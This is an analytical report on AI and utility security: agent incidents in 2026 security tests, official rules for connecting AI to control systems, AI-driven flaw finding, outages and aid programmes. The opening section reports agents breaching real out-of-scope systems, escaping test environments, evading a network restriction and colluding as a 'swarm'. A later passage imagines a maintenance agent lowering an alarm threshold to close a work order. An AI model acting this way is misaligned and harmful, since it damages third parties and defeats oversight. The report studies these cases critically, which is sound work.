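| Incident | Assigned task | Was attacking part of the task? | Was the real target in scope? | Who made the configuration error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Break into supplied test programs | Yes | No | ExploitGym's developers included impossible tasks; OpenAI's containment and monitoring fell short | Servers compromised; credentials, private data and code taken |
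| Claude Opus 4.7 | Break into a fictional company | Yes | No, but it had the fictional company's name | Anthropic and Irregular | Credentials taken; several hundred rows of live data exposed |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Break into a fictional company | Yes | No | Anthropic and Irregular | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; a security company breached |
| Anthropic's research model | Break into a fictional company | Yes | No | Anthropic and Irregular | One company's web application breached |
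| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | Break into a simulated network | Yes | No | AISI, through faulty task descriptions in some runs | None found |

In every case, the agent's task included attacking, but the real system it attacked was out of scope. The cases differ mainly in what the agent had reason to know when it attacked.

The case of Anthropic's research model is the clearest example of a test directed at the wrong system. The model had false information about where it was, did what the task called for and stopped when it worked out where it really was. The Opus 4.7 runs began in the same way, but the model exceeded its task once it recognised a real company and carried on. Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's test is harder to classify, because it asked the right question and then accepted a poor answer.

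The Hugging Face agents exceeded their task from the start of the attack. They had left the test environment through their own efforts, and many wrote that the target was out of bounds. The AISI agents also exceeded their task, though AISI can't say exactly when they understood that their actions were real. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The term fits because genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

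None of the incidents clearly shows an agent pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. Anthropic saw no evidence of this in its runs, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the assigned task. The closest case was on OpenAI's message board, where some agents stopped working on their own tasks to help what they called the "swarm". A few acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn about the scorer. Nobody had told any agent to sacrifice its result for the group. The group's purpose still came from the test, because its members were all trying to pass, so this is best seen as an extreme case of exceeding the task. It also shows that an agent can drift far from its instructions when other agents keep giving it new goals.

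All five rows count as autonomous AI behaviour because no person asked for or intended the harm. This includes the research model's attack, even though human error explains nearly all of it, because the label depends on who chose the action, not on who is to blame.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and the Associated Press linked this to OpenAI's decision to pause training of its latest models. The Press Trust of India instead attributed the pause to an agent that had got past a network restriction during a training run on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. Other cases include an OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare portal and incidents at Meta and Google. Classifying these incidents would require the same facts about the task, the permissions and the configuration. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident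 METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings.

### Growing danger or badly run tests

The tests were arguably the main problem. All the runs in the table lacked the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Agents faced tasks they couldn't solve or descriptions that were wrong, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop them. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI later found that using the instructions and software from its public products could reduce its agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more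 than a hundredfold. It calls these experiments preliminary, and nobody outside the company has repeated them.

Those faults made it possible for the agents to enter real systems and gave them part of the reason to do so. They don't explain why some agents continued after recognising that a target was real. OpenAI traced the tendency to break limits to training, not to the test. Configuration errors also happen outside tests. Two leading AI companies and a specialist government institute all made serious mistakes within a few months, so ordinary organisations are unlikely to set up their agents perfectly.

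Agents also cause some trouble during ordinary work. The actions flagged in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks included using a service's credentials to read private messages and altering a script to get around a safeguard. Astra received about one flag per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company that gave its agents 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about six flags a day. Most of the flagged actions would probably do little damage, but someone would have to check them.

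It is harder to establish whether the danger is growing. The number of disclosures can't show a trend, since they came close together largely because OpenAI's prompted others to look, and Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April. The research model stopped on its own and Astra had fewer flags, which suggests that newer models may also be better behaved. But the damage an agent can do when it goes wrong has clearly grown. AISI had long accepted the risk of giving its agents open internet access and says it was too slow to reconsider as models became more capable. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", which seems fair, though OpenAI also had several smaller warnings and didn't act on them.

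A better test would repeat the same challenges in a sealed simulation of the outside world, with solvable tasks, accurate instructions and the normal safeguards. It would measure how often agents still leave the assigned scope. If that rate were close to zero, the testers would be mostly at fault. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is some evidence for this, but a hundredth of a high rate may still be too high for an agent that can operate machinery.

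### How close the agents came to a plant

The reports from OpenAI, METR, Anthropic and AISI describe agents reaching cloud servers, code repositories, databases and web applications, all of which are IT. None describes an agent reaching OT or disrupting an essential service. Government portals are IT too, although people may depend on them for benefits or medical bills.

Luck may have played some part in this. Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets in search of a flag and attacked one that was poorly protected. The controllers at American water utilities that July were also on the open internet, some without a password. If an agent had found one during such a search and believed it was in a simulation, it might have changed a setting to see what happened. The model that stopped did so because it noticed an unfamiliar cloud account, and it would have had fewer clues about the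 owner of a controller on its own.

A utility that installs its own agent could have the same problem without any hacking. Suppose the water utility's maintenance assistant receives a work order to clear a low-level alarm on the tank, but the cause is a broken sensor, which no proper change of settings will fix. A persistent agent could lower the alarm threshold until the alarm stopped, then mark the job as complete. The work order would look like a success, but the tank would have no working low-level alarm. To prevent this, the utility can give the assistant an explicit way to report that a job is impossible and a login that can't change alarm thresholds.

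## Official rules for connecting AI to control systems

In late 2026, a utility that wants to connect AI to its controllers can get detailed official advice, but few binding rules mention AI. The most specific advice, which CISA and ASD's ACSC issued with partner agencies on 3 December 2025, carries no penalties. Europe's NIS2 directive and the security rules for American grids and water systems are legally binding but contain no duties specific to AI. The EU AI Act contains such duties, and those for high-risk AI in infrastructure start in December 2027.

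### A proposal to let AI set the chlorine dose

Suppose a water plant treats 10 million litres a day, enough for a town of about 25,000 people. A pump adds chlorine to kill germs, and a PLC sets the pump's speed based on the water flow and a sensor reading of the remaining chlorine. A vendor offers an AI system that would also read temperature, acidity and cloudiness, predict how much chlorine the water will use up, and adjust the dose every five minutes. Too little chlorine could let germs survive, and far too much would make the water unsafe to drink.

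The first of the joint guidance's four principles is to understand AI, including how it fails. If the utility starts drawing from a different river, the water may no longer resemble the model's training data, and the doses can become less accurate without any part breaking. The agencies advise training staff to check AI output by other means. At this plant, an operator could take a sample and measure the chlorine by hand. The utility, the vendor and any contractor who installs the system also need to agree who is responsible for each part of it.

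Under the second principle, the utility considers whether AI suits the job and what it would expose. The agencies recommend checking first whether established technology would be enough. At an average dose of 2 milligrams per litre, the plant uses 20 kilograms of chlorine a day, or 7,300 a year. If the AI cut that by 10% and chlorine cost $3 a kilogram, the utility would save about $2,200 a year, which would hardly pay for the installation. A plant fifty times larger would save about $110,000. The utility might still want steadier water quality at the smaller plant, but it should compare the AI with a better-tuned PLC. In the agencies' own fictional example, a company sets targets before it buys a system to predict generator failures, including 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs.

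The second principle also covers plant data. Network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic remain useful to an attacker for years. Readings such as flow and pressure go out of date quickly, but a model trained on them can preserve patterns of activity for much longer. The dosing vendor needs the readings but not the network diagram, so the utility should not share the diagram. If the vendor is foreign, its government may be able to demand the data.

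Utilities can settle much of this in advance in their contracts with vendors. The agencies want vendors to disclose what AI their products contain and where it runs, and to let operators turn AI features off. The utility should also find out whether the system can work without a constant internet connection and whether the vendor may train other models on the utility's data. Vendors should report any sign that the AI can give improper advice. This goes further than the usual duty to report security flaws, because a model can recommend a dangerous dose even if it has no flaw that an attacker could exploit.

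### Testing, oversight and fallback

The third principle covers governance and testing. The agencies recommend starting with simple test systems, moving to realistic ones that include real hardware, and only then testing in production. The utility could replay old records through the model, connect it to a spare PLC and pump, and then run it at the plant for a year while the existing controller stays in charge. Even a year may be too short. If a dangerous combination of cold, muddy water and high demand occurs once every five years on average, there is only about an 18% chance that it will occur during a one-year trial. The guidance doesn't specify how long the trial should last or what score the model must reach.

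The fourth principle covers oversight and failsafes. The agencies hold people responsible for physical safety whatever tools they use, and advise limiting how much AI actively controls without a person involved. They also want the AI to have its own identity in the logs. If the dosing model used an operator's login, investigators couldn't tell its changes from the operator's.

The utility also needs to know how often its monitoring will be wrong. A monitor that checks the dose every five minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks would produce about 105 false alarms a year. If the system has two real faults in the same year and the monitor catches both, 98% of the alarms will be false.

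The agencies advise setting thresholds at which control returns to a conventional system. For example, the PLC could accept chlorine targets only between 0.8 and 1.5 milligrams per litre. If the model's target fell outside that range or the model stopped responding, the PLC would return to its old program. The check should use a second chlorine sensor, so that one faulty reading can't affect both the model and the PLC. If the PLC fails as well, staff have to dose by hand, so the utility's emergency plan should explain how to bypass the AI and who can decide to do it.

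The guidance is hardest to follow where it favours a one-way flow of data out of the OT network. That works for a model that predicts when a pump will need maintenance, but a model that controls dosing has to send data back into the network.

One solution is to run the model outside the plant and have an operator enter its recommendations. Changing the dose every five minutes would require 288 entries a day, so the model would have to recommend doses much less often, perhaps once a shift. The other solution is to run the model on a computer inside the OT network, where it can adjust the dose directly. To receive updates safely, the utility could use a server in a buffer zone between the office and the plant to download each update and pass it inward, so that the plant's computers never connect to the vendor.

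### Zero trust around old equipment

Zero trust means that no user or device is trusted because of its network position alone. Each request has to pass a check of identity and circumstances, and designers assume that an intruder is already inside. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US departments and agencies including the FBI, applies this idea to industrial systems, known as operational technology (OT). The guide is advisory and aimed mainly at federal bodies, but any operator can use it. It calls applying office IT methods across the board to OT "neither reasonable nor feasible", because OT includes old equipment and has to be constantly available.

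CISA and its partners therefore place many of the checks around the controller. A vendor's engineer would first use two-factor authentication to log in to a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entrance for remote users. The engineer would have access only during an agreed maintenance period, and the host would record the session. The industrial gateway at Monterrey had no such barrier.

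The guide also describes read and write permissions for individual values inside a PLC. The dosing model could then change the chlorine target but not the pump's maximum speed or an alarm threshold. If an old PLC doesn't support this, the utility would need a gateway in front of it to block other commands. For emergencies, staff keep a "break-glass" account that bypasses the usual restrictions and leaves a record when someone uses it.

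For messages between machines, the guide ranks digital signatures above encryption. A signature lets the receiver confirm who sent a command and that nobody changed it on the way. If a certificate expires, the plant can still read the signed messages and keep running. But a model misled by a false sensor reading will send a wrong dose with a valid signature, so the PLC's limits remain necessary.

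Some of the advice requires a lot of staff time. The agencies suggest that engineers, operators and safety staff review every change to the control system, with a full backup before and after. They also recommend reviewing the incident plan every quarter and testing it at least once a year. A large electricity company can do this, but a town with two water operators will probably need outside help.

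### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or user assistance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition would probably apply to the five services like this:

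| Service | Probably a safety component | Probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Warns of dangerous pressure in a main | Schedules pumps for cheap electricity |
| Gas | Closes a valve when pressure gets too high | Forecasts how much gas to buy |
| Heating | Stops a pipe from overheating | Saves fuel within fixed temperature limits |
| Electricity | Cuts off a damaged line before it starts a fire | Predicts battery charge for planners |
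| Road traffic | Prevents conflicting green lights | Shortens queues within fixed, safe signal patterns |

The chlorine system is harder to classify. It probably qualifies as high-risk, because the chlorine is there to prevent disease and a bad dose could make people ill. The vendor could still describe the system as an optimiser that saves chemicals, and might argue that the PLC's limits make a dangerous dose impossible. If regulators accepted the argument about the PLC, a utility's own safeguards could take the AI out of the high-risk category.

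Official guidance on such cases is unfinished. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, seven weeks before the EU signed the new definition. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the high-risk category as narrow for infrastructure.

The vendor of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. It must also protect the system, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. This protection covers the attacks researchers have simulated on forecasting and dispatch models. The utility must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

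A utility that turns a general-purpose AI system into a dosing controller takes on the vendor's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original developer doesn't have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A small utility that builds its own controller might therefore have to prove the safety of a model it knows little about.

### The delay to December 2027

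The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and moved the date for infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Union explained that the technical standards and the national bodies that check compliance were late, which made the duties more burdensome than expected.

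The delay may last much longer for individual systems. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installs the dosing system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the high-risk duties, which gives vendors a reason to sell before the deadline. The exemption might also discourage a company from replacing an outdated model, because a major update could end it.

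Organisations that supply or use AI of any risk level must already take steps to improve their staff's understanding of it. The Omnibus relaxed this duty, and organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Security law that doesn't mention AI

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, covers energy, drinking water, waste water, transport and other essential sectors. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in turnover and assets. They must manage cyber risks through measures such as access control, backups, supply-chain security and staff training, and senior managers must approve these measures. After a significant incident, organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever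 is higher.

The directive's introduction encourages using AI to detect attacks, but its list of required measures contains nothing specific to AI. The general duties would cover the dosing system as software and its vendor as a supplier. Those duties also depend on national laws, which member countries had until October 2024 to pass. In May 2025, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 members that they had not fully done so. Germany's law took effect in December 2025. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments to simplify compliance, which need the approval of the European Parliament and member governments.

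American grid operators must also follow binding rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which NERC writes and FERC approves. They apply to the bulk power system, roughly the equipment operating at 100 kilovolts or more. Operators of the more important systems must, among other things, protect network boundaries, control remote access, assess security patches and record changes to software. Since April 2026, operators of lower-impact sites with vendor remote access have also had to be able to identify those connections and shut them off. Another standard, which FERC approved in 2025, requires monitoring of traffic inside protected networks, with deadlines starting in 2028.

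The CIP standards have no separate rules for AI, so the rules that apply to an AI tool depend on what it can affect. The main test is whether losing or misusing a system could harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. An optimiser that sends set-points to large generators would probably meet that test, while ERCOT's battery forecasts, which only inform staff, probably wouldn't. The standards don't cover most local distribution, so a model that controls many electric car chargers could fall outside the standards even if switching all the chargers at once would disturb the bulk grid.

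The federal rules for water are weaker. Under a 2018 law, drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks every five years, including risks to automated systems, and prepare an emergency plan. The smallest systems covered had until 30 June 2026 to certify their latest assessment and have six months after that to certify the plan. The EPA receives the certificate but not the assessment. The law doesn't prescribe specific controls such as passwords and has no provision on AI. The dosing plant would have to consider the AI as part of its automated systems, but it wouldn't need approval under this law to install the AI.

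Stronger rules are still at the proposal stage. A House bill introduced in 2025 would create a water-sector counterpart to NERC under EPA oversight. New York proposed cybersecurity requirements for its water systems the same year.

| Rule | Binding? | Specific duties for AI? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | No | Detailed advice | Available to any operator |
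| US zero-trust guide | No | None | Available to any operator |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes | Yes, for safety components | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | None | In force, with some national laws late |
| US CIP standards | Yes, for the bulk grid | None | In force, with monitoring duties from 2028 |
| US federal water law | Yes, above 3,300 people | None | In force, with last emergency plans due around year-end |

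### What the rules miss

Small operators have the least protection. NIS2 leaves out many of them, and about four in five American community water systems serve too few people for the 2018 law to apply. They can follow the joint guidance, but it is written for utilities that have security staff, a test system and enough buying power to negotiate a contract. A town that buys one controller can't dictate terms to a multinational manufacturer. Towns would have a better chance if they bought together or if their state wrote a standard contract for them.

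A utility can also acquire AI without anyone proposing it. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. If the vendor adds automatic dosing to the existing PLC software in a routine update, the utility may never carry out the assessment that a new purchase would trigger. At the more important grid sites, the CIP standards would require staff to authorise and record the new software version, but not to check whether it contained AI. Utilities could ask vendors to ship such features switched off, so that installing an update and activating the AI remain separate decisions.

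There is no accepted method for deciding when an AI system is safe enough to connect to control systems. The agencies point out that current international AI standards mostly fit office systems. They also consider it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are good enough for OT. Without a common test, two vendors can use different trials to claim that their dosing models are safe, and an inspector can't compare the models.

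There is similarly little evidence of compliance. The EPA's certificates don't show whether a utility fixed the problems it found. Under the AI Act, vendors of infrastructure systems will generally assess their own compliance. The binding CIP standards have stronger enforcement, including audits. That enforcement exposed 127 violations at one utility, which NERC fined $10 million in 2019.

Human approval can also be too slow. If the chlorine dose jumps at the water plant and an engineer takes 20 minutes to respond, about 140,000 litres will have passed the pump, though a storage tank may hold that water long enough for staff to stop it from reaching homes. On a small island grid, operators may have less than a second to respond. The agencies warn that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them, and recommend thresholds at which a person can intervene. For the fastest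 faults, ordinary automatic protection has to act alone, and people can only approve its settings beforehand.

### The argument over binding rules

The water attacks of July 2026 are the best argument for binding rules, because official warnings about exposed controllers had not prevented them. Customers couldn't protect themselves by switching to another water supplier. A utility also doesn't suffer all the harm from an attack, because homes, hospitals and businesses lose service too, so it may spend less on prevention than the public would want.

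Cost is the most serious objection. If compliance cost every utility $50,000 a year, a system with 50,000 connections would pay $1 per connection annually, while one with 500 would pay $100. Utilities might take that money from pipe replacement, which could do more for public health. A rule for small utilities would therefore need funding or shared technical staff, or many would fail to comply or cut something more important.

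Opponents can also challenge a regulator's authority. The EPA withdrew its 2023 inspection requirement after states and water associations sued, so a similar rule would be safer if Congress explicitly authorized it. FERC's authority over the bulk grid doesn't extend to most local distribution, which the states regulate. Covering car chargers and home batteries would probably require action by many states or a new federal law.

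How far the third objection, checklist compliance, applies depends on what the rule requires. A utility could satisfy a rule that demands an "AI governance policy" by producing documents, while its PLC still accepted any dose the model sent. A ban on internet-facing controllers and default passwords is also a checklist, but a useful one, because inspectors can test the result directly. Detailed legal standards for the quality of AI models would be premature while there is no agreement on how to test that quality.

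Independent limits and a working fallback are easier to check, and governments could require them now for any AI that can change a physical process. An inspector at the dosing plant could test both without understanding the model. The inspector could ask the operator to disconnect a test version of the model and see whether the PLC kept the chlorine within limits, then reconnect it, have it send a command for ten times the normal dose, and check that the PLC rejected the command.

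## Using AI to find and repair weaknesses in utilities

A limit on the chlorine dose reduces the harm an intruder can do, but it does not fix the weakness that let the intruder in. Fixing it takes several steps, carried out by researchers, equipment makers and utility staff. In 2026, AI models became very good at the first step, finding flaws in software. The remaining steps still depend on people and, in operational technology (OT), on when the plant can shut down.

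### From a flaw to a repaired controller

Suppose a researcher has an AI model examine the software of the PLC that runs the town's pump, and the model finds a way past the login. The researcher confirms the flaw on a real device and reports it privately to the manufacturer. The manufacturer writes a fix, tests it on each version of the controller and publishes it. The utility then has to find out that it owns an affected controller, try the fix on a spare PLC, and stop the pump to install it. Afterward, a technician checks that the login can no longer be bypassed and that the pump still starts and stops at the right levels.

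The times in this table are invented, but they show which steps AI can shorten.

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm the flaw | 30 | 1 | A person checks that it is real |
| Write, test and publish the fix | 60 | 20 | Tests on every version of the controller |
| Find the affected controllers | 14 | 2 | Devices missing from the utility's records |
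| Test the fix at the utility | 14 | 10 | A spare PLC and a technician |
| Wait for the yearly shutdown (average) | 183 | 183 | The plant has to keep running |
| Install and verify | 1 | 1 | A visit to the cabinet |

The total falls from 302 days to 217, but 69 of the 85 days saved come before the manufacturer publishes the fix. After that, the utility needs 196 days instead of 212. Being ready 16 days sooner usually makes no difference to a plant, because it still waits for the same shutdown. There is about a 4% chance that the plant catches a shutdown it would otherwise have missed and is protected a year earlier.

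The months after publication are also the riskiest, because a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that attackers can find the flaw by having an AI model compare the old and new software. Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint says that using AI to help attack a single organisation costs "$3 and three minutes". That is surely a best case for an attacker, but even at a hundred times the price, a flaw in rare equipment would be worth the effort.

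*Project Glasswing*, an article in POWER for the electricity industry, describes utilities' patching cycles as several days long. It contrasts this with the fastest AI-assisted attacks, which take 25 minutes to get from first access to stolen data, according to the security company Palo Alto Networks. A cycle of days may be realistic for office computers, but not for a controller that utilities can patch only during a yearly shutdown.

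In the meantime, the utility can protect the pump by putting a gateway that blocks the vulnerable function in front of the PLC. Security companies have had little reason to build such protection for rare equipment. Wieczorek gives the example of a critical device with only 12 units in the world, and expects AI agents to make tailored protection for it affordable. Such protection could be AI's most useful contribution to OT repair, because it avoids the longest wait in the table. But the prediction comes from someone who sells security services, and an engineer would still have to check that the gateway lets through every command operators need in an emergency.

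### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, so that they can find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026).

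By early June, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding some 150 organisations, including power and water providers (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*). Infobae cites a later count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, which apparently includes less serious ones. A verified flaw has been confirmed but not necessarily repaired. If each repair took one engineer one working day, repairing all 129,000 would occupy nearly 600 engineers for a year.

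It is unclear how many of these flaws are in industrial equipment. Dragos notes that most AI-assisted methods of finding flaws have been built and tested on IT systems. It is using Mythos Preview on its own OT monitoring software. Rockwell Automation, which made the controllers that attackers locked in July, joined Glasswing in September and said its teams were "exploring" ways to find and repair flaws faster. Neither company announced any repaired products.

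Infobae, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Duke Energy and other power companies asked the government and Anthropic for access to the model for months before receiving it in late summer. In June, Anthropic had predicted that models with similar abilities could become widely available, including to criminals, within six to twelve months. If that forecast is right, a utility that started in September had a lead of three to nine months over attackers, and would need much of that time to learn how to use the model. Restricting access keeps a dangerous tool from criminals, but delaying access for legitimate defenders shortens the head start that the restriction was meant to give them. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security teams that meet its requirements, but a town with two water operators has no such team.

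Such a town might once have expected help from CISA. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the agency would normally lead in working out how infrastructure operators could benefit from a new model, but that the administration had cut its funding and staff. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses models such as Mythos to tell defenders which flaws to fix first, according to S&P Global. That should help a utility with many fixes to make and few staff, if it has someone to install them.

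Anthropic launched its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October to reach infrastructure operators through their suppliers. According to Hitachi (2026), a founding partner, the programme builds Claude into the products and services of system integrators and security companies that operators already use. This is sensible because contractors often know a small utility's controllers better than its own staff do. Hitachi promises to join working groups and share its expertise in operational technology, but its announcement gives no budget, number of utilities or results.

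### Hurried fixes and the outages of November 2026

When AI finds flaws faster, organisations come under pressure to install fixes faster. Some officials blamed this haste for a series of American outages. On 12 November, Microsoft's email and meeting services failed for about a day. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country for four and a half hours, the longest such stop since the attacks of September 2001. On 17 November, a classified internal network at the NSA went down. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple also had failures within the same week.

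The evidence of a link to AI is strongest for the NSA outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patches for a flaw that researchers had used AI to find in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) quotes him as saying that systems were "not coming back as expected" after upgrades. The NSA mentioned only a "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance. Both accounts can be true, since installing patches is routine maintenance. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also suspected that multiple patches were to blame.

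Microsoft blamed server problems for its outage and found no evidence of malicious activity. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a bug that lay dormant in the software until something triggered it, leaving more than 80% of the gateway servers for Microsoft 365 unresponsive. A hurried update could have triggered the bug, but neither account reports one.

The explanations for the FAA's ground stop suggest that a hurried fix did not cause it. Protos names a router installed by a contractor as the main suspected cause, and President Trump blamed "very old equipment", which can fail without anyone having changed it.

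Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, offered one explanation for the whole series of outages. He ruled out a cyberattack and said AI was finding flaws so quickly that organisations had to patch them immediately, "often all at once", according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Clayton similarly described many institutions upgrading old systems at the same time. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the events completely unrelated, which is hard to reconcile with Warner's explanation. If several organisations had suffered outages while rushing to fix flaws found by AI, those outages would have had a common cause even without a common attacker.

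T.J. Marlin, head of the technology company Guardrail, told the Los Angeles Times that coincidence across so many systems was "statistically improbable". That depends on how many organisations are counted. If 200 organisations were large enough for an outage to make national news, and each had one every two years, there would be about two such outages a week on average. The chance of six or more in a given week would be about 1.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year would be roughly even. This calculation does not account for the severity of the outages, and the ground stop was exceptional. Still, the number of failures alone is weak evidence of a shared cause.

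To settle whether hurried fixes contributed to these failures, investigators would need each organisation's record of what it changed in the hours before the failure, why, and whether it had shortened its normal tests. Without those records, it is reasonable to believe that hurried fixes contributed to the NSA outage, to treat the claim about Microsoft as unproven, and to doubt the claim about air traffic.

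A utility that rushes a fix could stop its own pumps. If a water company has 400 identical controllers and installs a fix that stops them, doing so everywhere in one night would stop all 400. Installing it on ten first would reveal the fault while the other 390 kept running. Those 390 would stay exposed for a few more days, but that is usually better than risking a town's water supply.

### A thousand false alarms a day

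Utilities can monitor equipment that they can't yet repair. Anomaly detection software learns from an OT network's traffic which computers normally contact each controller, when, and with what commands, then flags deviations. Plant traffic is often more regular than office traffic, because a PLC may take commands from the same SCADA server for years.

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a network generates 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them hostile. A detector that catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alerts are real. Spending five minutes on each alert would take staff 84 hours of work a day, or the full shifts of ten or eleven people.

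Catching the last 1% of hostile events would add one true alert every ten days. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would help far more, because the detector would raise only about 10 false alerts a day and half of its alerts would be real.

A utility can sometimes accept missing individual events in exchange for fewer false alarms. If the 10 hostile events all belong to one break-in, staff need to catch only one of them to start investigating. A detector with a 50% chance of catching each event would catch at least one 99.9% of the time, if the misses are independent. This doesn't work for an attack that needs only one or two messages, such as setting a new password on a controller. Fixed rules suit those attacks better. Staff at a small utility seldom change a PLC's password, network address or program, so an alert for every such change outside planned maintenance would rarely be false.

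A language model can also sort the alerts. If it dismissed 95% of the false ones and kept 90% of the true ones, staff would see about 50 false alerts and 9 true ones a day. POWER reports that Amazon's cloud business used AI to cut the time its security engineers spend analysing logs from an average of six hours to seven minutes. That figure measures speed at a company with excellent records, so it is weak evidence of accuracy at a water plant. The model should rank alerts rather than delete them, because an attacker can plant instructions in the log text it reads.

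Sorting existing data may matter more than collecting more. Palo Alto Networks research cited by POWER found that in 75% of breaches, the victim's logs contained signs of the intrusion, but these were scattered across separate tools and nobody acted on them. However, sorting cannot reveal an attack that never raised an alert, as can happen when false values travel in otherwise normal messages, so a utility still needs checks on the physical process.

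### Aid for utilities without a security team

Most small utilities have nobody to read even 50 alerts a day. Several programmes announced in 2026 offer them free help, but most of what was promised has yet to produce results.

On 31 August, the White House and Texas launched Project Watershed 250, a pilot for water and wastewater utilities. Participants receive assessments, hands-on help with repairs and new defensive tools, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. The state's cyber agency carries out the work, with the EPA and CISA as federal partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and 3,000 wastewater plants. The official announcement didn't specify how many would take part, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches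 Program to Secure Water Systems in Texas*.

WaterWorld's *Trump administration launches Texas water cybersecurity pilot* mentions $135 million in state funding, which set up Texas Cyber Command in 2025 to protect state and local governments generally and is not the water pilot's budget. The pilot is due to last six months, until about the end of February 2027, and no results appear to be public yet.

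The consulting company Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, announced the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation on 20 October. It offers monitoring software, hardware, installation and training to American water, electricity and gas utilities with annual revenue below $100 million. Accenture, Dragos and SANS Institute (2026) say they will initially commit about $10 million and reach up to 500 utilities in the first phase. That averages about $20,000 per utility, including services whose value the founders set themselves. More than 50,000 utilities fall below the revenue limit, so the first phase would reach about 1% of them.

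The foundation builds on a Dragos programme that already gives more than 100 utilities free access to its software, though access alone doesn't show whether anyone acts on the alerts. The founders also have a commercial interest, since utilities that come to rely on free monitoring may later pay for it. Accenture agreed to buy a majority of Dragos for $3.25 billion, according to CyberScoop. A small utility can still reasonably accept the help, but it should find out what happens when the free period ends.

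Anthropic has a separate programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $15 million in credits for using its models. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, and districts that run power or water systems may also qualify, according to StateScoop. At $100,000 each, the money would cover 150 recipients. SC Media's *Anthropic launches $15 million cyber defense program for state and local governments* reports that California and Texas are among the first participants and that Anthropic provides weekly training. The credits can pay for a model to search a utility's software for flaws, but not for physical repairs such as sending a technician to replace a modem at a well.

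| Effort | Promised | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits; about 200 organisations | At least 129,000 verified flaws; repairs not counted |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Claude in suppliers' products and services | No results reported |
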